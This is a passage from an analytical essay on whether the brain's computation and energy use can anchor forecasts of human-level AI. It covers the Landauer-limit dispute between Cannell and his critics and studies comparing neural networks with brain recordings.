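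- human-level AI will come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning;
- neuroscientists will learn enough to inspire an AI design before anyone can simulate a whole brain;
- AI systems that surpass people will be much better than people at designing their successors, so progress beyond the human level will be sudden;
- people will be able to understand powerful AI systems well enough to show that they are safe.

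A forecaster who treated these as separate questions would make the same mistake as the analyst with the two valves. If the first expectation turned out to be right, the others would become more likely too.

Salamon and colleagues use biology as evidence about this factor. If intelligence rests on simple principles, evolution should be able to produce a cleverer animal by adding more of the same brain tissue. If it is a collection of tricks, more of the same tissue should not help, because it would not supply the missing tricks. Brain size is correlated with ability among people, among rats and across species, which favours simple principles. So does the separate evolution of complex learning in octopuses and their relatives, in crows, parrots and elephants, and in primates. However, some evidence suggests that the first nervous systems may have been a very unlikely accident, and the history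 of AI includes both general methods and special tricks. They conclude that the evidence weakly favours simple principles.

The argument has the structure that the analysis of black holes requires. Facts about animals change the probability of a general claim about intelligence, and that claim changes what people should expect from machines. The argument doesn't depend on brains and computers being alike in detail.

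But the later history of AI doesn't fit their factor neatly. Salamon and colleagues expected simple principles to produce breakthroughs and a collection of tricks to produce gradual progress, some of it from added hardware. Modern neural networks learn by a simple, general method, yet much of their progress has come from added hardware. The trained networks are also very hard to understand, even though the learning method isn't. The factor combined the simplicity of the learning method with the simplicity of the finished mind, and these turned out to be different. Anyone who proposes a shared cause risks treating two unknowns that vary separately as one.

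Their factor also does not directly affect the amount of computation. If intelligence follows from simple principles, engineers may find a design that needs far less computation than the brain uses, and a measurement of the brain would then be a worse guide to how much they need.

### The difficulty of the task

The difficulty of the task links the brain's FLOP/s to a machine's more directly. Some tasks may need a lot of computation however good the design. If human-level intelligence is one of them, both the brain and an AI system will need a lot, and if it is easier than people think, both could manage with less. Norton would call this shared difficulty the fact that covers both cases.

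To see how strong a link this gives, split each figure into two parts, again in powers of ten. T is the computation the task would take with an excellent design. W is the extra that evolution's design uses, and V is the extra that the engineers' design uses:

B = T + W

A = T + V

Suppose T, W and V are independent, and that T and W contribute equally to the uncertainty about the brain. If B is one unit higher than expected, half of the difference is probably due to the task and half to waste in the brain. The estimate for A should therefore rise by half a unit. In other words, if the brain figure is ten times higher than expected, the machine's estimated requirement rises about threefold. With a standard deviation of 2 for V, the correlation between A and B is 0.24, and learning B exactly reduces A's standard deviation only from 2.12 to 2.06.

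If the estimate of the brain's computation rises tenfold, Cotra's calculation raises the estimated size of the AI model tenfold too. That is right if people already know how wasteful the brain is, because a surprisingly high estimate must then mean that the task is harder than they thought. Yudkowsky's principle leaves the model's size unchanged, which is right if people already know how hard the task is, so that the brain must be more wasteful than they thought. Nobody knows either of these things, so the right answer is probably in between. The overhead, meaning the computation the model needs relative to the brain, is then negatively correlated with the estimate for the brain, because a surprisingly high estimate is partly a sign of waste that engineers could avoid.

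Yudkowsky has good reasons to think the brain is wasteful, and says its software is not even 1% efficient. But waste alone doesn't weaken the link between the brain's computation and the difficulty of the task. If the brain always used exactly a thousand times as much computation as an excellent design, we could find the difficulty of the task exactly by measuring the brain's computation and dividing by a thousand. His argument from inefficiency is a reason to lower the estimate, but to show that the brain is uninformative, he would also have to show that the amount of waste is highly uncertain.

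Arithmetic shows how uncertain it can be to estimate the computation a machine needs from the computation a brain uses. Yudkowsky gives the example of adding 16,986 and 11,398. A person who takes ten seconds, with a brain that performs 10^15 operations per second, uses up to 10^16 operations on a sum that a computer does in one. Only part of the brain works on the sum, but even if that part were a thousandth, the gap would be 13 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who used mental arithmetic to estimate how much computation a pocket calculator needs would have guessed far too high.

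Vision supports the forecasters' analogy better than arithmetic does. Animals have depended on vision for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to remove much of the waste, and early computers were far too slow to do it well. Salamon and colleagues point out this contrast and suggest that people handle unfamiliar problems by adapting abilities that evolved for something else, for instance by using mechanisms for visual imagery to think about abstract ideas. If so, abstract reasoning may be more like arithmetic than vision, and the amount of computation the brain uses for it may be a poor guide to how much a machine needs. The brain should be a better guide for the perception and movement that much human work also requires.

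The brain's figure could be related to a machine's in two other ways. A physical limit on efficient computation would tie the two together if both were close to it. They could also be related if engineers copied the brain, because a machine that used the brain's methods might inherit some of its resource requirements, even if an undiscovered method could do the same task with far fewer resources.

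## Comparing what brains and computers consume

Yudkowsky's argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* would make any comparison of what brains and computers consume useless, even though physical limits might tie the two amounts together. He applies the forecasters' reasoning to electricity, expects everyone to reject the result, and concludes that they should reject the original too.

### The twenty-watt argument

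The argument has four steps:

1. The human brain runs on about 20 watts.
2. Nobody would infer that human-level AI will also run on about 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power.
3. Forecasters who start from the brain's FLOP/s reason in the same way. They measure how much of a resource the brain uses, assume that an AI will need a similar amount, and look for the year when that amount becomes available.
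4. If this reasoning were valid in general, it would work as well for energy as for computation. It doesn't work for energy, so it isn't valid in general.

A forecast based on watts would have failed, because ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, already drew about 150 kilowatts in 1945, enough to power several thousand brains.

The obvious reply is that brains and computers use energy very differently. Neurons use energy from food to pump ions across their membranes, while chips pass electric current through transistors. Yudkowsky answers that the two will use computation just as differently. He thinks people see the problem with comparing energy use only because they know something about how each system uses energy.

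This is why Yudkowsky claims that anyone who learned how both systems use computation would give up the comparison. He says he has often learned about a subject and then realised that almost any fact about it would have moved his opinion in the same direction.

The four steps refute a general rule that an AI will need as much of every resource as the brain uses, but forecasters don't need that rule. A comparison can fail for one resource and work for another. For the aeroplane, power per kilogram gave the right decade, while energy per kilometre would have given the wrong one. Because of the argument, though, forecasters do have to explain why computation is a better resource to compare than energy.

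Comparing the energy use of brains and computers also remains useful when we know how both work. *Information Thermodynamics*, a review of physics and neuroscience, puts the brain's consumption at 10 to 20 watts and that of a supercomputer running a "realistic" brain simulation at about 400,000 watts. Knowing how the two machines work helps engineers explain this ratio and predict how it will change. The comparison is useful if people can predict the ratio, however different the mechanisms are.

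### When Karnofsky would forecast from power

Karnofsky replied that he would be interested in a forecast based on power if the world were different. He listed the conditions:

- People had a reasonable measure of power that counted only what went into meaningful computation and left out gratuitous waste.
- AI performance improved systematically as systems used more of this power.
- AI systems were only now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power use.
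- They were also only now succeeding at tasks such as vision and speech recognition, which probably mattered in evolution and which programmers had failed to describe precisely.
- AI seemed to reach insect-like abilities at around the time it used insect-like amounts of power.
- No other measure with similar properties was clearly better.

He thinks computation is a better measure than power, because the main use of extra power would be more computation. He also sees more reason to expect scientists to match the brain's use of computation, which depends on software, than its use of power, which depends on hardware. Even if power met all the conditions, he would treat the forecast as one tool among others.

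Computation meets the condition about useful work poorly, because developers can calculate how many FLOP a training run takes but not how many the result needed. They can often delete many of a trained network's connections without changing its behaviour much. Estimates for the brain are even less certain, since Carlsmith's main method gives a range of four orders of magnitude. Power has the same problem, because the brain's 20 watts include whatever its cells need to stay alive.

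The evidence that performance rises with computation is much stronger. Larger networks with more training have done better for over a decade, and developers were still building bigger data centres to train them in 2025 and 2026. But this evidence hardly distinguishes computation from power, because with any given kind of chip, twice the computation takes about twice the energy. The largest training sites of 2025 drew more than 100 megawatts. In about three minutes, such a site uses as much energy as a brain uses from birth to age 32, about 2 × 10^10 joules. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) also describes brains as learning over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy.

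Over longer periods, energy use and computation do not rise in proportion, because newer chips do more computation per joule. At any one time, performance rises with computation, but algorithmic progress lets newer models match older ones with less of it, so a given amount of computation does not correspond to a fixed level of ability.

The clearest advantage of comparing computation rather than power is that it better matches when AI abilities emerged. Computers passed the brain's power consumption in the 1940s but were still useless at vision decades later. They came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's estimated FLOP/s much more recently, around when they began to recognise images and speech well. By 2021, the best image classifiers included the right label in their first five guesses about 99% of the time on a standard test, compared with up to 95% for trained people.

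That coincidence is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, it takes 25 years to fall by three orders of magnitude. Someone could therefore say at any time in a 50-year period that a technology was "only now" within three orders of magnitude of the brain, above or below.

The comparison with insects also favours computation, though not by much. A bee has about a million neurons. If each uses as much energy as a human neuron, the bee's brain runs on about a fifth of a milliwatt, roughly a millionth of what a chip for training neural networks uses. Cotra's computation-based match between a honeybee and AlphaStar fits Karnofsky's condition, but only if playing StarCraft is about as impressive as what a bee does.

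Data movement is a serious alternative to computation as a measure for comparing brains and computers. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers on a chip may take about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), while fetching them from memory can take 64,000 times as much. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains and computers by how fast they pass information between their parts. It estimates that the brain handles between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 "traversed edges per second", up to ten times as fast as the supercomputers of the time. Measured in FLOP/s, however, the best supercomputers had already passed Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

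Forecasters can therefore use Karnofsky's conditions to give a reasonable answer to the criticism that they could just as well have used watts. But most of the advantage comes from timing, and a forecaster who counted data movement could meet several of the same conditions and forecast a different date.

### Yudkowsky's case that brains are inefficient

A physical limit can link brains to computers only if both come close to it. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell expects that if brains are efficient, human-level AI will become feasible only near the end of Moore's law, the long trend towards smaller and cheaper transistors. If brains are very inefficient, he thinks AI's arrival is less closely tied to that point and would probably come well before it.

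Yudkowsky is confident that brains are very inefficient, partly because neurons are slow. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything a brain does in the time it takes to perceive something can involve no more than about 100 sequential steps. The brain compensates by doing a huge number of things at once.

A fast serial processor, which does one thing after another, can imitate many slow ones by doing each one's work in turn, but many slow processors often can't imitate a fast one. If a calculation has a thousand steps and each needs the result of the one before, a thousand slow processors can't finish it any sooner than one slow processor could. Yudkowsky imagines having to build a word processor on hardware whose processors each take only 100 steps a second. The program might need a billion of them working in parallel,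 mostly to look up stored answers, but that would not show that word processing requires so much computation.

He makes a similar argument about noise. A precise machine can easily imitate an imprecise one by adding random errors, but an imprecise machine needs many extra parts to be precise. Adding two 16-bit numbers exactly would take more synapses than transistors, because synapses are noisier.

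Yudkowsky's other reason is energy. To recover after each spike, a neuron pumps thousands of ions through every stretch of its fibres. He estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. He contrasts it with ATP synthase, the molecular machine that makes the cell's fuel, which may be close to 100% efficient. Evolution has had more than 1.5 billion years to improve ATP synthase, far longer than it has had for neurons, and general intelligence is more recent still.

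### What the Landauer limit allows

The thermodynamic limit in question is Landauer's principle, which Carlsmith used to cap his estimate of the brain's computation. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves one. The laws of thermodynamics don't allow the total number of possible states to shrink, so the surroundings must gain what the bit loses, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum is:

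k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 3 × 10^-21 joules

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T is body temperature in kelvin.

Comparing the brain with this limit requires an estimate of how much energy it uses per bit. *Brain activity and cognition* reports that Laughlin and colleagues measured about 5 × 10^-14 joules per bit of visual information in blowflies, which is 17 million times the limit. The review also gives the energy per bit as 10,000 molecules of ATP, but the two figures don't agree. A molecule of ATP releases about 8 × 10^-20 joules, so 10,000 of them would release only about 270,000 times the limit. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million times the limit lies between the two.

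According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert also expects neurons to be very far from the theoretical limit, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send one bit along its fibre. He points out that some other processes in cells, including protein assembly, are very efficient.

*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* gives a very different figure, putting the brain at 79% of the maximum possible efficiency. It assumes the brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, and calculates that the Landauer limit for this work is 2.37 watts. At 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, 2.37 watts is enough to erase 8 × 10^20 bits a second. The calculation counts this many erasures because it treats each new pattern of voltages in the brain as erasing the old one. If the brain does 10^15 useful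 operations a second, that is 800,000 erased bits per operation. The paper calls the estimate rough, and it is hard to believe that thinking requires erasing so many bits.

The disagreement is mostly about what to count. Carlsmith calculated that the brain could make at most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second if it operated at the Landauer limit. If it is half a million times less efficient than that, it performs the equivalent of about 1.4 × 10^16 erasures a second. So every estimate of the brain's energy efficiency depends on an estimate of how much it computes, which is the quantity forecasters wanted to find.

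### Cannell's case that brains are near the practical limit

Cannell thinks Yudkowsky compares the brain with the wrong limit. A signal with only the minimum energy is useless, because thermal noise flips it almost half the time. With five times as much energy, the error rate falls to about 1%. Conventional chips use much more energy than that.

He also thinks a synapse does far more than erase a bit. It stores the strength of a connection, multiplies the incoming signal by it and adjusts it during learning. Cannell compares this to multiplying numbers with a precision of eight bits. To do that with a varying current instead of digital switches, he estimates that a device needs about 100,000 charged particles, each with at least 0.1 electronvolts of energy (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). For a brain that performs 10^14 such operations a second:

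100,000 × 0.1 × 1.6 × 10^-19 × 10^14 = 0.16 watts

With 10^15 operations, the figure is 1.6 watts. Cannell adds as much as one more watt for sending signals along the brain's wiring. He puts the brain's total consumption at about 10 watts, which on these assumptions is within one or two orders of magnitude of the minimum.

His argument about memory is easier to check against existing machines. A chip for training neural networks keeps most of its connection strengths in separate memory a few centimetres away. Cannell assumes that a brain-sized network has 10^15 bits of them, and that moving a bit one nanometre costs 10^-19 joules. Moving them all three centimetres then takes:

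10^15 × 10^-19 × 3 × 10^7 = 3,000 joules

Doing this 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids this power use by storing each connection strength in the synapse that uses it and sending only the neurons' signals over long distances.

Cannell also sees the brain's slowness as a sensible tradeoff. He estimates that a circuit like the brain's could run a thousand times faster, but would then use about 10 kilowatts. If it ran a million times faster, it would use 10 megawatts and become hotter than the surface of the sun. A fixed supply of energy can run either a small, fast network or a large, slow one, and Cannell thinks the large one is more useful to an animal.

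### The objections to Cannell

Cannell repeated his case in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), where he wrote that Yudkowsky was out of his depth on thermodynamics. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel found Cannell's analysis impressive but couldn't judge it himself, so he then posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023).

One of the eventual winners, who writes as DaemonicSigil, argued in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that Cannell had confused engineering problems with laws of physics. A reliable bit has to hold more than the minimum energy, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Physics also doesn't require multiplication to use noisy currents. A digital device could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, about 20,000 times less than Cannell's method needs.

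DaemonicSigil's figure supports Yudkowsky even if Cannell is right about what a synapse does. At 0.32 electronvolts each, 10^15 multiplications a second would take 0.00005 watts. The brain uses about 400,000 times as much power, which is close to Yudkowsky's figure of half a million.

The critics also rejected Cannell's minimum energy for sending signals, because physics sets no minimum for moving a bit from one place to another. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell had acknowledged that light and superconducting wires can carry signals with little loss, but considered both impractical inside a chip.

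Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, argued in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that even ordinary wires could do far better. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, so engineers use that voltage in the wires too. A wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a readable signal. Since the energy lost rises with the square of the voltage, the higher voltage wastes:

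(500 / 0.7)² = 510,000 times as much

To save that energy, engineers would need either switches that work at very low voltages or billions of tiny voltage converters. Byrnes knows of laboratory demonstrations of some of the necessary parts, but doesn't expect commercial chips to use them soon.

Another critic tested Cannell's minimum on a real cable. Of one watt sent into 100 metres of a certain coaxial cable, 0.906 watts is lost as heat, and the cable can carry up to 160 billion bits a second. This gives:

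0.906 / (1.6 × 10^11 × 100,000 mm) = 6 × 10^-17 joules per bit per millimetre

Cannell's lower bound was about 10^-14 joules, more than 150 times as much. He replied that thick cables save energy by taking up space that a brain or chip doesn't have. This is a reasonable point about design, but it means his bound was not a law of physics. He later regretted calling the bound "fundamental" and agreed to specify that he meant limits on conventional computers.

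In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), Gietelink Oldenziel says he once gave a talk on Cannell's ideas but had since become much more sceptical of them. He thought Cannell's model of wires was probably invalid, but found much of the discussion of design trade-offs sensible. He judged the contest as a layman, so the worked examples are better evidence than his verdict.

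Brains are very far from the thermodynamic limit, as Yudkowsky says, though they may be much closer to the limit of what people can build with conventional methods. Only that practical limit could link brains to the AI systems of the next few decades, and the link is much looser than a thermodynamic one would be, because engineers can change materials, voltages and cooling in ways that evolution couldn't.

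### Energy efficiency and algorithms

Even a firm physical limit would leave out most of what a forecaster needs to know. The energy a task takes is the product of two quantities:

Energy for a task = number of operations × energy per operation

The dispute about ions and wires concerns the energy per operation, but Cotra and Moravec needed the number of operations, which depends on the algorithm. The two can vary independently, so even a chip at the Landauer limit can run a very inefficient program.

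Yudkowsky infers too much when he uses the energy needed to pump ions to suggest that the brain's software is inefficient. At most, this energy use shows that evolution leaves some kinds of waste in place. Cannell's case for efficient hardware likewise doesn't establish that the software is efficient. He leaves software out of *Brain Efficiency*, and later called his argument about software "softer and less quantitative". He also grants that the brain is probably inefficient at newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

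A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compared Cannell's method to asking how much brain it takes to simulate one brain, since the answer is one no matter how much of the brain's activity is necessary for thought. Cannell replied that a system that does everything the brain does could not use many orders of magnitude less energy on a conventional computer. But an AI can transform the economy without doing everything a brain does.

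Cannell's best evidence about algorithms comes from vision. People can recognise a complex scene in 0.1 to 1 second, and each stage of processing takes about 10 milliseconds, so the brain uses 10 to 100 stages. He infers that its visual circuits use close to the minimum number of sequential steps.

But using few steps can require more computation in total. Another commenter gives the example of calculating the sine of an angle. A program with only two clock cycles must look up the answer in a huge table. With ten cycles, a much smaller table is enough, and with 200 the program can calculate the answer without a table. Brains are too slow to run thousands of quick steps in a row, so evolution could not have found a method of seeing or reasoning that needs them, however much computation it saved.

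This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a machine could need fewer operations than a brain, but not his certainty that it would need far fewer. Cannell points out that a serial method can use most of its time and energy fetching data from distant memory. A parallel method that does more operations close to the data can use less of both overall. Nobody knows how much of general intelligence would benefit from long chains of steps.

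Energy efficiency affects how many AI systems people can run more than it affects when the first one works. A human-level system that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $17,500 a year, less than many salaries. One participant in the discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* calculated that running 250 million such systems would take 5 trillion watts, which the participant estimated was more than the whole world was producing. Limited power could therefore slow the growth of an economy that depended on these systems, but a laboratory could easily power the first one.

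## How far artificial neural networks resemble brains

Facts about brains could also inform estimates for AI if the two are alike. They might be alike because engineers copied the brain, or because brains and machines arrived at similar solutions to similar problems. Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher, and Jacob Cannell argued about the first explanation in the comments on Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky.

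Shimi took Yudkowsky to be describing two paths through a space of possible designs, one taken by evolution and the other by human researchers, who have insights that evolution lacked. The paths may not lead to the same region, so anyone who predicts the resources needed for one path from those used on the other has to show that the paths are connected.

Cannell thought the burden of proof was closer to the reverse. He found it unsurprising that engineers and evolution took different paths, since evolution would take a different path if it ran again. Engineers also know about the brain, and he described deep learning as partly an effort to reverse-engineer it, openly so at DeepMind. He argued that if one search fully reverse-engineers the result of another, both end in the same place, even by different paths. Shimi answered that DeepMind's way of working is still nothing like evolution's.

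Shimi's objection, like Yudkowsky's, is strongest against the evolution anchor. Cannell's reply can support only estimates that start from the finished brain. It also depends on the word "fully", because engineers who copy part of a design take on only some of its resource requirements.

### What engineers took from the brain

The basic unit of a neural network comes from neuroscience. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified nerve cell that adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough, and artificial neurons still work roughly this way. Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision in the 2010s, look for the same small pattern at every position in an image. Kunihiko Fukushima built an early version around 1980 and modelled it on what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats.

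The usual training method, backpropagation, has a much weaker basis in biology. It works backwards through the network from each error, calculating how much each connection contributed. This calculation depends on the strength of connections further along the network, but synapses carry signals in one direction, and neuroscientists know of no way for that information to travel back to a neuron. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, calls the method "famously biologically implausible" and notes that standard systems still depend on it.

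The brain may do something related to backpropagation. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether each neuron gets its own teaching signal or all of them share one. They rewarded mice for controlling two intermingled groups of four or five neurons each, and they report individual signals in the dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs. Nearly all modern learning algorithms use individual signals, so the result makes the brain's method look more like a machine's, but it doesn't show that the brain uses backpropagation.

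Computer hardware influenced the design of transformers, the networks behind modern language models, more than biology did. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) point out in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that transformers suit the parallel processing of graphics chips. Vision researchers have tried adding feedback connections, which are important in primate vision, but these are hard to run on such chips at large scale.

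Engineers borrowed the neuron and an early layout for vision from biology, but the parts that largely determine how much compute training takes came from elsewhere. Reproducing what a group of neurons does also need not take as much computation as the neurons' complexity suggests. For example, a small cluster of neurons drives the muscles of a crab's stomach. Its workings are extremely complicated, but its output is a steady rhythm that a programmer can produce with one line of code.

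### Comparing networks with monkey and human vision

Brains and networks could still have become alike without one being copied from the other. To test this, neuroscientists show the same pictures to an animal and to a network. They fit a formula that predicts each neuron's response from the activity of the network's units, then check its predictions on pictures they left out of the fitting. Another method is to check whether pictures that produce similar activity in the brain also do so in the network.

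About a year after the image classifier AlexNet started the deep learning boom in 2012, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects respond to pictures much as neurons do in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. These networks matched the neurons' responses better than a network trained directly to predict those responses. The object-recognition networks were trained without brain data, so the match is good evidence of convergence.

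Many researchers expected better networks to match the brain more closely. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tested this by training more than 600 networks of different sizes on different amounts of data. They compared each one with recordings from four visual areas in primates, and also checked whether it confused the same objects as primates do. With C as the training compute in FLOP, their results fit two curves:

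Match with neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × (C / 10^13)^−0.16

Match with behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × (C / 10^13)^−0.06

A score of 1 is the highest possible. The curves give these values:

| Training compute | Match with neurons | Match with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10^19 FLOP | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 0.48 | 1.00 |

More compute makes these networks behave more like primates, but their match with neurons levels off at about half the maximum. The last row extends the curves far beyond any network trained in the study, so the perfect agreement in behaviour is a projection.

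Linsley and colleagues found that networks matched monkey neurons better as their accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of classifying pictures, rose to about 70%, and worse after that. They also ran hundreds of networks on a version of the test that people had taken, and 111 scored within the human range and four above it. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched monkey neurons no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

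To find out why, the researchers asked people to mark the parts of each picture that helped them recognise the object, and worked out which parts the networks relied on. The most accurate networks increasingly used things people ignored, such as background textures and watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the same parts as people, the match with monkey neurons improved. The divergence therefore results from how engineers train networks, and engineers could reverse it if they had a reason to.

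In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision network from Meta, and compared them with human brain recordings. Larger versions matched the recordings better, as did versions trained on everyday photographs instead of satellite or microscope images. But a fiftyfold increase in size, from 21 million parameters to 1.1 billion, raised the average correlation only from 0.096 to 0.107, which looks a lot like the plateau that Gokce and Schrimpf found.

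High scores may also be too easy to get. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision networks with the brain activity of ten people watching short videos. Networks with very different designs and training got nearly the same scores. On one measure, the best of them predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did.

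Höfling and colleagues then set a harder test. Each region of the visual cortex resembles some regions more than others, and this pattern is very stable from person to person. A network that worked like a given region should show the same pattern of resemblance to the other regions. Even the top-ranked networks often didn't. They conclude that ordinary scores can identify networks that are useful for predicting brain activity, but are weak evidence that a network computes the way the brain does.

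### Comparing language models with the brain

Language shows a similar plateau. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) compared eight language models, each at 34 points during training, with five sets of recordings from the brain's language network, a group of regions that respond to sentences but hardly at all to arithmetic or music. The models had between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

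The match rose sharply early in training, while the models were learning grammar, and peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It then levelled off or fell, though training continued to 300 billion tokens. The models' knowledge of the world and their reasoning kept improving afterwards, with little effect on the match. That makes sense if the language network mainly handles sentence structure and other parts of the brain do the reasoning.

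Researchers disagree about whether larger language models match brain activity more closely. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes several studies in which they did, including one in which the match grew with the logarithm of model size. But larger models have more internal units, which gives the procedure that fits them to brain data more to work with. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same number of units from every model, size no longer reliably predicted the match. The type of training can also affect the match. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) evaluated 14 open models and found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, improved both performance and the match with brain scans.

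The resemblance is more than a statistical accident. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), an overview, describes an experiment in which researchers used a GPT-based model to choose sentences it predicted would excite or quiet the brain's language network. The sentences had those effects in new participants. The overview calls language models the best available models of the language network but adds that this network "is not the whole mind", and forecasters want to know about the whole mind.

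### Whether networks converge on each other

If any good learner must reach the same solution to a problem, networks should also come to resemble each other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they do. It argues that pictures and text both reflect the same world, so networks that learn from either will arrive at the same underlying description of it. A network that must handle more tasks has fewer workable descriptions to choose from, and a larger network is more likely to find a good one.

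"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares models by which items they treat as similar. For each picture, it lists the other pictures that a vision model treats as most similar. It does the same for the pictures' captions in a language model, then counts how many picture-caption pairs appear in both lists. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones agreed more with each other. Better language models also agreed more with vision models.

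Part of this trend comes from how researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 40-layer models give 1,600. Wider layers also inflate many measures of similarity. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that any remaining match was due to chance, and used the result as a baseline.

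After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Models' representations still grew more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart items are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match across all layers can itself remove the overall trend, so they consider the question open. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the similarity between vision and language models has held up in newer systems when the captions are clean and informative. This similarity remains far below that between two models of the same kind.

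Huh and colleagues suggest that networks resemble brains for the same reason, since both have to extract the structure of the same world. If so, the difficulty of the task is a shared cause of the kind that makes the brain's figure informative. But the resemblance could also come from the training data. People take the photographs and write the captions, so both kinds of model learn what people notice and how they group things. Language models in particular learn from text that people wrote. A model can pick up human categories this way without doing anything like the computation that first produced them.

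### What a match implies about compute

Even if convergence turned out to be strong, the match scores wouldn't show that brains and artificial networks use a similar number of operations. The scores show which inputs two systems treat as alike, but don't measure how much computation either system does.

AlKhamissi and colleagues found that untrained language models, with random connection strengths, matched the brain about half as well as trained models usually do. These models resembled the brain mainly in combining each word with the ones before it.

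The training compute a network needs to reach a given similarity to the brain also depends on its design. In Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments, convolutional networks matched the brain fairly well from the start, while transformers needed much more training to catch up. With enough data, all the designs reached similar levels.

A rough calculation shows how little the score constrains the cost of running a network. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that 3 billion parameters are enough to predict brain scans about as well as larger language models do. Such a model performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 6 × 10^9 FLOP. At four tokens a second, close to reading speed, that comes to:

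4 × 6 × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^10 FLOP/s

If the language network were only a hundredth of the brain, Carlsmith's central figure would imply that it performs 10^13 FLOP/s, about 400 times as much as the model. The network may need far less computation than that, or the model may predict the network's activity without doing most of the computation the network does. The second explanation is plausible because each point in a brain scan averages over a huge number of neurons.

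A machine can be good at its task without matching the brain. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes language models that researchers trained to lose their resemblance to brain activity. One of them predicted words as well as before, though such models did worse on tests of linguistic skill. In vision, networks reached human accuracy while their match to the brain was getting worse. These results favour Yudkowsky's view that engineers can find their own way to an ability, but they don't show whether that way takes more or less computation than the brain's.

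To estimate compute, a forecaster has to compare the resources a brain region and an artificial network need for the same performance, as Carlsmith did with the visual cortex. The brain recordings mainly help the forecaster choose which region to compare with which network.

### Mice, monkeys and machines

Comparisons across animals come closer to measuring resources, because a mouse's brain is much smaller than a monkey's. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* reports that networks with only four convolutional layers match the mouse's visual cortex as well as much deeper ones do. This fits the anatomy, since the mouse's visual system has fewer stages than a primate's.

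In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025), Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues recorded more than 29,000 neurons in the first visual area of the cortex while mice viewed up to 65,000 natural images. Networks with two convolutional layers predicted over 70% of the variation in the neurons' responses. Similarly simplified networks worked for the same area in monkeys, which suggests that this early stage of vision is simple in both animals.

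These results give some support to the idea that an animal with a simpler visual system corresponds to a simpler network. But they are about the number of layers, not the number of operations, and cover only vision, so they don't show what a mouse-sized network could do. Ideally, a forecaster would compare AI systems with a bee, a mouse and a monkey, and check whether systems that match each animal's brain in computation also match the animal in ability. The Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition, gave AI agents virtual versions of tests that psychologists use on animals. Such tests allow fairer comparisons than comparing StarCraft play with what a bee does in its life, but an agent of any size can fail one because nobody trained it for that kind of task.

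### How much a child and a language model learn from

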